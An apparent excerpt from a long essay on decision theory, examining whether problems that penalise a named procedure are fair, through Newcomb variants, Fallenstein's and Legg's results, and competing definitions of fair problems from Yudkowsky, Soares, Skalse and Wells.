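A rival that always takes the same act is harder to explain in this way, because it wins without computing anything. The theorem is about what agents get, and an agent can win without knowing that it will. So the theorem still holds even if the rival was lucky. One can argue that it was, because an agent would need extra computation or a stronger axiom to know that its act would win. This is true in Checker's evil problem, where the missing knowledge is that PA is consistent.

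In drnickbone's version of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has a good reason to take both boxes without doing any extra work, since the dominance argument applies whatever the simulated TDT agent does. The objector then raised a similar case in which box B is full if a UDT agent would take only box B after being told that the CDT agent takes both. The real and simulated UDT agents both receive this information. If they both take only box B, the UDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

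Information about the rival therefore helps the agent only if the simulated copy in the problem lacks it. This is consistent with the stronger optimality result, which requires the agent's axioms to prove the rival's outcome as well as its act. The UDT agent knows that its rival takes both boxes, but what the rival gets depends on what a UDT agent with the same information does. If the UDT agent's axioms could prove that the rival gets $1,001,000, the agent would take both boxes to get the same amount. The simulated agent would do the same, so box B would be empty and the axioms would be false.

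Another reply is to let T choose at random. If T and the copy in the problem each toss a fair coin to choose between two acts, every agent's act differs from the copy's half the time, so T does as well as anyone else in the evil problem. The objector thought this suggested that some procedure might be optimal, provided that the problem has no access to its random choices. Fallenstein answered with drnickbone's problem in which the prize goes to the act that T is least likely to take. A commenter on another post suggested giving the agent a random password before the predictor copies it. Copies of the agent would share the password and could still act alike, so Newcomb's problem would work as before, but the rest of the world could not read the password. A copy written into a problem in advance would not have it and could match the agent only by chance.

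The theorem does not cover random choice, because a procedure in provability logic is a fixed list of formulas, each of which is either true or false.

### Sequences that a predictor never learns

The theory of prediction contains a similar pair of results. In the forecasting contest that Cover studied, an adversary makes a deterministic forecaster wrong in every round by revealing the opposite of each forecast. If the forecaster, or predictor, is computable, meaning that some program calculates each of its guesses, then a program can also write out the adversary's digits in advance:

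xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here p is the predictor's guess from the digits so far.

For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The sequence built against it is the simple alternation 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A predictor that guesses 1 first and then always guesses that the digit will change gets every digit right.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Carnap's method assigns probabilities instead of making outright guesses. Putnam's sequence repeats one digit until the method assigns that digit a probability above one half of coming next, and then switches for one step. It does this again and again, so the method never stops making errors on a sequence that a computer could generate.

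In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg used the simpler construction to study how powerful a computable predictor can be. He said a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence, even though the program that generates that sequence would predict it correctly from the start, as is true of any computable sequence. As in Fallenstein's theorem, the sequence is constructed after the predictor is fixed, and each new predictor needs a new sequence.

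Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any limit on complexity, some predictor learns every computable sequence up to that limit, but the predictor must be about as complex as the limit. A more complex predictor can learn more sequences, just as modal UDT can solve more problems with a stronger consistency axiom, but each still fails on some. Legg also showed that any given system of axioms can prove a predictor's full power only if that power is below some limit.

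A sequence of fair coin tosses, by comparison, is equally hard for every predictor. Any predictor that cannot see the tosses in advance, even one that no computer could run, makes 500 errors on average over 1,000 tosses. On the alternating sequence, the predictor that predicts repetition gets all 1,000 digits wrong, while the one that predicts change makes no errors.

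## Definitions of a fair problem, tested on both kinds

In an evil problem, the named procedure T does worse than a rival that always takes one fixed act. The problem still sounds fair, because any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome. Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents in it counts against an agent's rationality. He also requires that the agent do worse systematically and expect to do so, which excludes bad luck and unforeseen disasters.

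These requirements are not enough, as he shows with a version of the smoking lesion problem. A gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, but the gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A gum-chewer with the gene can expect to do worse than a non-chewer without it, but is still right to chew. We therefore need a condition on how the problem treats its agents.

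### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky's condition applies to a problem's mechanism, the method that computes what each agent receives. He defines two classes of problem:

- In an **action-determined** problem, the mechanism refers to no property of the agent except acts it has already taken.
- In a **decision-determined** problem, the mechanism refers to no property of the agent except its decision-type, which is the choice it makes, or will make, at some decision it faces in that problem.

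Newcomb's problem uses the agent's decision-type twice, first when the predictor fills box B at seven in the morning and again when the agent chooses at eight. The agent has not yet acted at seven, so the problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because the agent's act reveals its choice.

The decision must be one that the agent faces in the problem itself. This excludes a case from Yudkowsky and Soares in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The payment depends on what the agent would do in a different problem.

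A causal theorist may accept only action-determined problems as fair. On this view, the purpose of decisions is to bring about good effects through one's acts, so rewarding people for what they are predicted to decide is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a passing driver for a rescue after reaching home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. A selfish driver who is a good judge of character will help only a traveller who will pay, because the driver wants the $100 and does not care how the traveller reasons.

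But a real driver's judgement depends on more than the traveller's decision. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe they will keep their word. Yudkowsky therefore calls the real-life case "decision-contaminated" rather than decision-determined.

### Why matching outcomes are not enough

We might try to recognise a decision-determined problem from its history, by checking whether everyone who took the same act got the same outcome. Yudkowsky's example of two vaccines shows why this fails. How long a vaccine makes someone ill depends on their genotype:

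| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | ill for a week | ill for a month |
| Genotype 2 | ill for a week | ill for a day |

Suppose that everyone who has ever taken vaccine B happened to have genotype 1. Going by the records, vaccine A always causes a week of illness and vaccine B always causes a month. Yet people with genotype 2 who know all the facts would be foolish to choose A. Yudkowsky therefore requires that the mechanism not refer to genotype, algorithm or anything else about the agent except its decision-type.

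Records can also make a fair problem look unfair. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time about every agent and its errors are random. Two agents that both take only box B may then receive different amounts, even though the mechanism uses nothing about them except their choice.

A realistic version of Newcomb's problem has the same weakness as the vaccines. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the predictor examines each participant and may also use facts such as age, school grades and place of birth. It is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, so its record could match that of the predictor with random errors. But its mechanism uses age and grades, so the problem is not decision-determined. The paper argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the predictor did this and used only the simulated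 choice, the problem would be decision-determined. So whether Newcomb's problem meets the definition depends on how the predictor works. Nozick's original version doesn't meet it, as Yudkowsky points out, because it penalises agents for flipping a coin.

### Three other definitions

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They hope someone will make this notion precise and that a single decision theory will then match or beat every other theory on all fair problems.

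Extensionality is more exact because it covers every possible agent, not just those that have faced the problem so far. The vaccine problem fails this test once we include someone with genotype 2 who takes vaccine B. But extensionality concerns only results. A program could check whether an agent runs T, then pay $100 through one line of code if it does and through another if it doesn't. This problem is extensional, since every agent gets $100, but it is not decision-determined, because its mechanism refers to the agent's algorithm.

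*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* states a stricter condition, that the agent's decision theory has no direct effect on its utility:

U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and decision theory d

Here U(a, d) is the utility an agent would get if we set both its act and its theory, and U(a) is what it would get if we set only the act. Newcomb's problem can violate this condition. If we change an agent's theory from CDT to EDT, the predictor may fill box B, and the agent then gets more even if we force it to take both boxes.

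### Testing the definitions

The table shows which problems meet each definition. In the version of Newcomb's problem used here, the predictor runs the agent and never errs. The last row is the game that pays $100 to any agent that does not act like a copy of T.

| Problem | Action-determined | U(a, d) = U(a) | Decision-determined | Informally fair | Extensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
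| Deterministic Death in Damascus | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Discrimination | no | no | no | no | no |
| Alphabetical Box | no | no | no | no | no |
| Acting like a copy of T | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus get the same entries because both use a prediction of the agent's choice. Death writes in his book before the agent travels, so the problem is not action-determined. It also violates the condition on utility. If an agent's theory tells it to stay but we force it to flee, it survives, whereas an agent whose theory tells it to flee meets Death in Aleppo. The problem is fair under the other three definitions. Death studies the past state of the world, but what he writes always matches the agent's choice, so we can describe the mechanism using that choice alone. Agents that make the same choice therefore get the same outcome.

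Discrimination fails every test because its predictor reads the agent's code, and the Alphabetical Box fails because the payoff depends on how the agent reached its choice. In both problems, agents that make the same choice can get different outcomes.

All five definitions therefore exclude a penalty based on T's identity but allow one based on its output. In the game with the copy, the program compares the agent's act with the value of `T(rules)` and never checks whether the agent runs T. That value, like the $100 prize, is the same whichever agent is in the slot. When T itself is in the slot, its output is also a fact about the agent, but that fact is the agent's decision-type, which a decision-determined problem may use.

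The informal definition also requires accurate beliefs, and the game meets this requirement because Fiona, the FDT agent, correctly believes that her copy will do whatever she does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the game creates a difficulty for their definition, and say that the game is intuitively unfair to her.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a similar example without a predictor. The agent may take one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box is empty if T permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. If T permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and a rival who takes the other box gets $2,000. If T permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and a rival who takes the other box gets $1,000. If T permits taking either box, the opaque box is empty, and a rival who always takes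 the transparent one does at least as well as any follower of T.

Skalse points out that someone could set up this problem without knowing anything about the agent, as long as they could compute what T recommends. The boxes also have the same contents for everyone. When T is CDT, causal theorists therefore cannot say that the richer agents had better options, as they can about agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem. The problem is also action-determined, so they cannot call it unfair for failing that condition.

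### Gloria and the map

Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, that no other agent can outperform on any decision-determined problem. In such a problem, a given choice leads to the same outcome, or the same lottery over outcomes, no matter which agent makes it. Gloria knows what each choice leads to and takes the one with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky similarly says that no agent can outperform CDT on action-determined problems.

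The game with a copy of T is both action-determined and decision-determined, so we can use it to test Gloria by replacing T with her own procedure. Suppose the copy goes left. The map then gives $0 for left and $100 for right, so Gloria goes right. But the copy runs the same procedure on the same rules, so it must also have gone right. If we suppose the copy goes right, then by the same reasoning both go left. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so no deterministic procedure can fit Gloria's description in this game.

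Yudkowsky says that Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a specification of the problem from a small file. The program would still have to work out the map from that specification. In Newcomb's problem, it can do this by trying each answer in turn. In the game with the copy, it also has to find out what T does. Gloria can run T to find out, unless she is T, in which case she would have to run herself without end. T can therefore read the whole specification and still be unable to work out which act wins before it chooses.

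Giving Gloria the map separately helps only if the copy doesn't have it, as with the UDT agent that learned what its rival had decided. If both have the map, they follow it and act the same way, which makes the map false.

A theorem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* relies on a similar assumption. It shows that if U(a, d) = U(a), CDT does at least as well on average as any theory that makes every agent take the same act, provided that CDT agents correctly estimate the effects of their acts. In a game built against a CDT agent, those estimates cannot be correct. If the agent expected $100 from going right, it would go right, but so would its copy, and going right would then pay nothing. Starting from unusual beliefs doesn't help the agent because, as Skalse notes, the problem can also specify the copy's starting beliefs.

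Gloria's description is consistent in Problem 1, the version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega simulates a fixed agent, but she does badly there. Suppose Omega simulates Gloria. The map gives $1,000 more for taking both boxes whatever is in box B, so she takes both. The simulated Gloria does too, so box B is empty and she gets only $1,000. No agent can get more in this problem, but a TDT agent gets $1,000,000 when Omega simulates its own procedure.

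### Banning copies of a named procedure

One proposed repair is to call a problem unfair if it simulates a specific procedure rather than whichever agent is present. The forum contributor who suggested this also noted a difficulty, that a predictor might in effect run T even if the computation isn't labeled T. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every piece of code whether that code always gives the same answers as T.

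Looking at the payoffs doesn't help either. Suppose that T's copy goes left, and replace the call to the copy with that answer:

```
def plain(agent):
    if agent(rules) == "left":
        return 0
    return 100
```

This program gives the same payoff for each act as the game built against T, so the two problems have the same map. But `rules` now stands for the text of the new program, which shows that going right wins, so any sensible T goes right. T loses only the game in which it would have to work out its own choice to find the map. A definition that considers only the map, as extensionality does, therefore cannot exclude the game with the copy and keep the plain one.

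It can also be unclear whether a predictor tracks the agent or uses a fixed copy, because the answer may depend on when we change the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines Fiona, builds a model of her and fills the boxes. If Carl, the CDT agent, replaces her before the examination, the predictor will model him instead. If he replaces her afterwards, the contents of box B will still depend on the model of Fiona, which is then a fixed copy.

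*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* offers a way to measure cases in between. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when we set the agent's theory to CDT instead of EDT. Δ is 1 if the predictor adapts completely and 0 if the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's theory. On the paper's assumptions, CDT agents earn more on average than EDT agents when Δ is less than the contents of box A divided by the possible contents of box B. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001. A ban on fixed copies would need to include a minimum Δ for a fair problem.

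### Swapping the copy

In the footnote about Fiona's copy, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest instead comparing her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's in "act differently from Carl". They say they do not know a principled, general way to turn one such problem into the other, or whether a counterpart always exists.

For the short programs, we make the swap by replacing T with whichever agent is in the slot. The game with the copy then becomes the game that tracks the agent, which every deterministic agent loses, so Fiona no longer does worse than Carl. The swap does not always make agents do equally well. With the swap in Skalse's boxes, an agent that takes only the transparent box gets $1,000, and one that takes only the opaque box finds it empty.

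In Problem 1, a CDT agent finishes $1,000 ahead of a TDT agent. Swapping the simulated TDT agent for a simulation of whichever agent faces the problem turns it into Newcomb's problem, where the TDT agent does far better. A causal theorist can object that the CDT agent now faces an empty box, so the comparison just repeats the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

It is also not always clear which copy to replace. In the variant discussed earlier, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. Suppose we want the corresponding problem for an EDT agent. If we replace the TDT simulation, the EDT agent takes only box B and gets $500,000 on average, because the simulated CDT agent still takes both boxes. If we replace the CDT simulation, both simulated agents take only box B, and the EDT agent gets $1,000,000. Both versions contain one copy of the EDT agent and one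 copy of a rival, so the description of the swap does not determine which version to use.

### Altering T or restricting the comparison

Altering T slightly, such as by renaming a variable in its code, doesn't help unless it makes T choose differently from the copy. Skalse considers a patched procedure that follows T everywhere except in the problem built against T, where it takes the opaque box. If T takes the transparent box, the patched procedure gets $2,000. But another problem can be built around a copy of the patched procedure. Adding exceptions for a whole series of such problems would still produce a procedure that someone could copy.

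Calling a problem unfair to T whenever a one-line exception would raise T's payoff would excuse far too many mistakes. Yudkowsky describes an exception that makes a CDT agent take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If the agent adopts it before the predictor acts, its payoff rises from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Newcomb's problem would therefore be unfair to CDT by this test, and so would any ordinary problem in which a procedure makes a mistake that an exception could correct.

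Skalse also considers restricting which agents we compare. Two agents' situations are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences for both, experientially equivalent if both agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if both assign the same probability to every proposition. In the problem built against T, the situations of a T agent and a rival are physically and experientially equivalent. But if the agents know which procedures they follow, they disagree about what each act is evidence for, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent.

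If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the rival's success does not show that it outperformed T on the same problem. But the requirement also rules out comparing CDT and EDT agents in Newcomb's problem if they know their own theories. Each can predict its own choice and infer what is in box B, so they hold different beliefs about the box. Taken literally, the requirement is even stricter, because two agents that foresee different choices already have different beliefs about what they will do.

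Another suggestion from the forum discussion is to call a problem unfair when an agent can get as much as possible for itself and still get less than some other agent. To apply this test, we have to decide what an agent could have got by acting differently. CDT and FDT differ in how they define this, and the table uses both definitions. It assumes that the TDT agent is the one Discrimination penalises.

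| Agent and problem | Most it could get, prediction or copy fixed | Most it could get, prediction or copy changing to match | Most that any agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| TDT agent, Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| T, game with its copy | $100 | $0 | $100 |

If the prediction or copy changes to match the agent's act, Newcomb's problem is fair, while Discrimination and the game with T's copy are unfair, which is the result functional theorists want. If they stay fixed, Discrimination is still unfair, but Newcomb's problem is unfair to Carl and the game is fair to T. The test can exclude penalties on output, but only for someone who already accepts FDT's way of supposing a different act.

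## Cases that fit neither kind neatly

Newcomb's problem resembles the problems that every agent loses because its predictor, like Death, tracks whoever is choosing. It also resembles the problems that punish a named procedure T, because some agents still win the large prize.

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

The program for Newcomb's problem contains no copy of CDT, although CDT agents reliably leave with $1,000, as if the problem had been designed to punish them. If the predictor simulated a fixed CDT agent instead of the agent playing, agents that take one box would lose their lead. CDT agents fall behind only when the predictor responds to each agent's own choice.

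Causal theorists say that the richer agents got their money for being irrational. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), prefers "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before the choice and is not caused by it. He answers the question in his title by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, since there was no million to take when they chose.

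Joyce wrote a conversation on this subject for his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The predictor is a psychologist who pays the million into the player's bank account. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel explains that she and the psychologist both knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, and Irene takes this as an admission that taking the money was a mistake. Rachel disagrees, because she thinks people of either type should take the $1,000, though refusers also have the million. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

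In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells defends Rachel's position with the Bluecomb problem, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month usually gets $1,000,000, and a green-eyed player who takes both usually gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player is richer, but loses $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans agents' brains and expects those with a certain neural property, E, to take one box. On this account, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have E, just as the blue-eyed player is rich because of eye colour.

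The comparison leaves out a difference that even a CDT agent would act on if it had the chance early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The agent accepts the first because it will cause the predictor to fill box B, and refuses the second because it won't affect whether the agent gets cancer. Committing to take one box in Bluecomb would be just as useless, since it can't change anyone's eyes, but an agent that commits before the scan in Newcomb's problem can change what the scan finds. Wells could reply that this shows only that E is worth having, which Rachel has already conceded, and that it is too late to acquire E once the scan is over.

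Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful being could reward people for having a gene or for reasoning in a particular way. But Omega fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, however they reach the decision. He therefore proposes that a rational agent may envy someone's genes but never their mere choice, since the agent could make the same choice. He advises Rachel to "Just do the act you envy," because all she envies about Irene is Irene's disposition to refuse the money.

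In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this reply, the predictor punishes two-boxers, whatever theory they follow. Someone might argue that agents have no say in which procedure they run, but it is much harder to argue that they have no say in what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality begs the question. We can say that a predictor who pays alphabetical choosers rewards a bad rule because we know from other problems that the rule is bad, but whether taking one box is irrational is the point in dispute.

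Causal theorists have produced several cases to show that a reward need not make an act rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes someone who is rewarded for each honest belief in the conclusion of a fallacious argument, though the rewards don't make the arguments any less fallacious. Schwarz points out that most people who fly first class are rich and that passengers choose their own tickets, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to become rich. In *Poor one-boxers*, taking both boxes brings $10 more today and $1,000 tomorrow, but the players care only about today's money. The two-boxers end up richer and can mock the one-boxers, although nobody chose for the sake of the $1,000.

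A functional theorist can accept all three cases. The first rewards a belief, the airline ticket has no influence on the passenger's wealth, and the players in the third don't want the extra money. In Newcomb's problem the agents do want the million, and the functional theorist thinks whether they get it depends on what their procedure outputs.

Lewis asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will leave $1,000,000 only for agents who make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standards. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there if it takes only box B, and y its probability if it takes both. EDT favours one box when x is greater than y + 0.001. If the agent is sure that the prediction is correct, there are three possibilities:

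- If x is less than y + 0.001, taking one box is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. Then x is 1 and y is 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If x is greater than y + 0.001, taking both is irrational, so the predictor rewards that. Then x is 0 and y is 1, another contradiction.
- If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Then x and y are both 0 and cannot differ by 0.001.

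The predictor cannot carry out the policy he announced, because an agent that expects a rich reward for a choice has a reason, by EDT's standards, to make it. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff because both sides are consistent: one-boxers can hold that irrationality is rewarded only when the agent doesn't expect it, and two-boxers can hold that it is rewarded in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis's proof does not rule out a game that puts EDT agents at a disadvantage by including a copy of them. An EDT agent that knows the copy will match it expects $0 from either act, so neither act is irrational by its standards. The game is therefore not the impossible one he described, and agents that act differently from the copy still win.

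Wells thinks that differences in agents' wealth can be good evidence about their rationality if the agents had equal opportunities. Newcomb's problem fails this condition because the box is usually full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers. The game with a fixed copy of T meets it because the prize is in the same place whoever is choosing. Functional theorists hold instead that agents have equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem but not in the game with the fixed copy.

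Wells also constructs a problem with equal opportunities in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, which we can assume is perfect, has forecast which the agent will do and has set a light:

| | Forecast: takes it free | Forecast: pays |
|---|---|---|
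| Cheque in the box | on | on or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | on or off, by coin toss | off |

The agent can look at the light first, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. If the light is on, an EDT agent treats paying for the box as proof that it holds the cheque, and so values paying at $3,000. It values taking the box free at ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. If the light is off, the values are about −$3,667 for paying and −$4,000 for taking the box free. The agent would therefore pay for the box in either case and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free and averages −$1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free whether the light is on or off, and averages $1,000, and its better result cannot be due to a fuller box.

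### A predictor weaker than the agent

The functional theorist's defence of Newcomb's problem is that the predictor cares only about the agent's choice. This is less clear when the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem attributed to Gary Drescher, is a version of Newcomb's problem with such a predictor. We can write it as a program in which the predictor searches for a proof of limited length that the agent will take only box B:

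```
def agent_simulates_predictor(agent):
    box_a = 1000
    if short_proof(agent, "B only", N):   # no proof longer than N
        box_b = 1000000
    else:
        box_b = 0
    if agent(rules) == "B only":          # the choice
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

Suppose the agent can search for much longer proofs than the predictor can. It can carry out the predictor's whole search and learn what is in box B before it chooses. The contents no longer seem to depend on its choice, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever they are, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent to the end, and it finds no proof that the agent will take only box B, because the agent takes both. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that always takes only box B, without calculating anything, gets $1,000,000, because the predictor needs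 only a short proof to predict its choice.

The stronger agent would do better if it didn't use what it knows. A forum contributor suggested that it could prove that relying on any proof longer than N yields only $1,000, and then rely on a shorter proof. The reply was that an agent could prove this, but under the existing theory it had no way to disregard a long proof once it had found one.

The discussion under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* raises doubt about whether taking both boxes is a mistake. In the formal versions of the problem, the agent cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would let the predictor prove anything, including that the agent will take only box B, whatever the agent does. An agent that can't rule this out has some reason to take both. It is still worrying that the agent can prove that taking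 only box B would bring $0 but not that it would bring $1,000,000. As with Slepnev's agent, nothing checks the statements about acts the agent does not take.

Whether the problem is fair depends partly on which agents we compare. In a related version, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that immediately takes only box B gets $1,000,000, but one that does so after a longer calculation gets nothing. This version is therefore not extensional, and resembles Nozick's penalty on coin-flippers, which also depended on how the agent reached its choice. But the stronger agent that loses in Agent Simulates Predictor takes both boxes, and gets the same $1,000 as an agent that takes both without thinking. We would need a slow agent that takes one box to show that the predictor penalises slowness.

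Some contributors to the forum discussion regard the problem as unfair for this reason. One had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, including problems written in provability logic, and found that Agent Simulates Predictor fit none of them. Provability logic allows proofs of any length, so it cannot express a limit such as N.

Another contributor argued that the problem looks fair in a long series of such games, each with more computing power than the last. Both players could work out what had happened in all the earlier games, and the predictor could learn from that record. The predictor would eventually expect whatever the agent's policy led the agent to do, regardless of the agent's code. But a much stronger agent could also work out each forecast and do the opposite. The agent therefore can't assume that the predictor will be right in the first game, and would have to learn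 from somewhere that it will be.

Dai objects to defining such problems as unfair. He counts a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this one captures something about bargaining. The contributor he was answering suspected that it is impossible to solve this problem without doing poorly elsewhere, but Dai sees no sign of that. He replied that if one theory does well on problems like this and another on the rest, a third could identify the kind of problem and then apply whichever of the two suits it.

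This argument is plausible, but it works only if the predictor can also follow the step that identifies the problem. If the third theory identified the problem by running the predictor's whole search, there might again be no short proof that the theory takes only box B. A quick inspection of the rules might avoid this. Dai had a candidate, UDT2, which he thought did better on this problem than UDT1.1, an earlier version of his theory, but was less elegant than he had hoped. Fallenstein's theorem doesn't rule out his proposal, since the evil problem for such a procedure may be a different one.

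### Copies that must act differently

A procedure can also lose to its own copy when there is no predictor and nobody wishes it harm. Suppose that two players each choose A or B without communicating, and that each wins $10 if their choices differ:

```
def act_differently(agent_1, agent_2):
    if agent_1(rules) == agent_2(rules):
        return 0
    return 10
```

These rules don't mention T or any other procedure. But if the second player runs T, the first player faces the game built against T. If we instead put the same agent in both slots, whichever agent it is, we get the game that tracks the agent.

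T therefore suffers a penalty on output merely because it is common. Suppose that 90% of a large population run T, which chooses A, and that the rest always choose B. When players meet at random, those who run T win 10% of the time and average $1, while the others win 90% of the time and average $9. If only 10% ran T, the figures would be reversed. Such a game could arise in an underwater construction project staffed by copies of one AI system. Radio works badly underwater, so the copies need to divide up the work without meeting to discuss it.

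How well two copies can do depends on what distinguishes them:

| What the copies receive | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| The same inputs, with no randomness | 0% |
| The same inputs and independent coins | 50% |
| Inputs that differ by one bit | 100% |

The first two results match those for an agent trying to escape a Death that simulates it, and copies that toss fair coins average $5 each. If one bit differs between the copies, they can follow the rule "choose A if the bit is 0 and B if it is 1" and win every time.

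The copies also need a way to arrive at the same rule. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out how UDT1.1 does this. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to that history if it implements f. The agent picks the mapping with the highest total, then looks at its input and returns the output that the mapping assigns. In this game there are four mappings, and the copies' combined winnings under each are:

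| Output if the bit is 0 | Output if the bit is 1 | Combined winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for first place, so the copies also have to break the tie in the same way, for instance by taking the first on the list, which they can do because they run the same calculation. The original UDT1 saw its input and then chose an output for that input alone. But the value of choosing A when the bit is 0 depends on what the other copy does when the bit is 1, which is still undecided. If each copy assumed the other would choose B, both would choose A and win nothing.

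Random choice succeeds much less often as the number of copies grows. Suppose n copies choose among n acts and win only if all their choices differ. Independent random choices succeed with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 50% for two copies, 22% for three and about 0.04% for ten. The copies can succeed every time if each receives a different number. For ten copies, this takes four bits per copy.

The game is hard to classify until we know what inputs the copies receive. If the inputs are identical, every deterministic procedure loses to its own copy. If they differ by one bit, a procedure that ignores the bit still loses, but one that uses it wins.

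### An opponent that gives way to a rock

In the bargaining game over $10 described earlier, an opponent that follows LDT asks for $1 when it faces a rock with "$9" painted on it, but does not give in to an agent that has turned itself into such a rock. The demand is $9 in both cases, so the opponent seems to be reacting to something other than behaviour.

The opponent doesn't have to refuse outright to discourage such tricks. Suppose that it gives in to a demand for $9 with probability 0.55. The player making the demand then averages 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 it could get from an even split. The opponent could treat every such demand this way, or only those from rocks that an agent has made:

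| Player | Opponent checks where the rock came from | Opponent treats all $9 demands alike |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rock | $9 | $4.95 |
| Rock that an agent made to exploit the opponent | $4.95 | $4.95 |
| Agent that names $5 | $5 | $5 |

In the right-hand column, the payoff depends only on the number the player names, so the game is extensional. In the middle column it isn't, because two players that name $9 get different amounts. The rules are the same in both columns, so whether the game is extensional depends on the opponent's strategy. An opponent that treats all demands alike averages $0.55 against a natural rock, but could get $1 by always giving in.

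Even the opponent that checks can ignore the player's code and ask whether anyone would have made the demand if they had expected a refusal. A natural rock would have $9 written on it in any case, but an agent would not have bothered to make a rock that nobody gave in to. On this view, the opponent responds to what the agent would do, much as Newcomb's predictor does. However, the agent made its decision before the game began. If the problem includes making the rock, the opponent responds to a decision made within the problem, so the problem can be decision-determined, but if it starts with the rock already on the table, the opponent responds to the rock's history.

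Dai's version of the game is even harder to classify. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the opponent is a powerful predictor, concludes that it will foresee a 9 and answer with a 1, and writes down 9. The UDT agent does just that. Unlike a rock, the human asked for $9 only because they expected the opponent to give in, but they still get $9. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the player with more computing power does worse because it treats the other side's move as fixed.

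In the forum discussion of the rock, defenders of LDT called the game unfair because the payoff depends directly on the player's algorithm. A critic replied that if a game against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, LDT agents should not count as fair agents either. He compared the claim that LDT is best on fair problems to saying that the best runner in a race for tortoises is a hare. He proposed allowing an agent only if a game against it would be an allowable problem, and said his proof that no agent is rational in every problem would still apply to the remaining agents.

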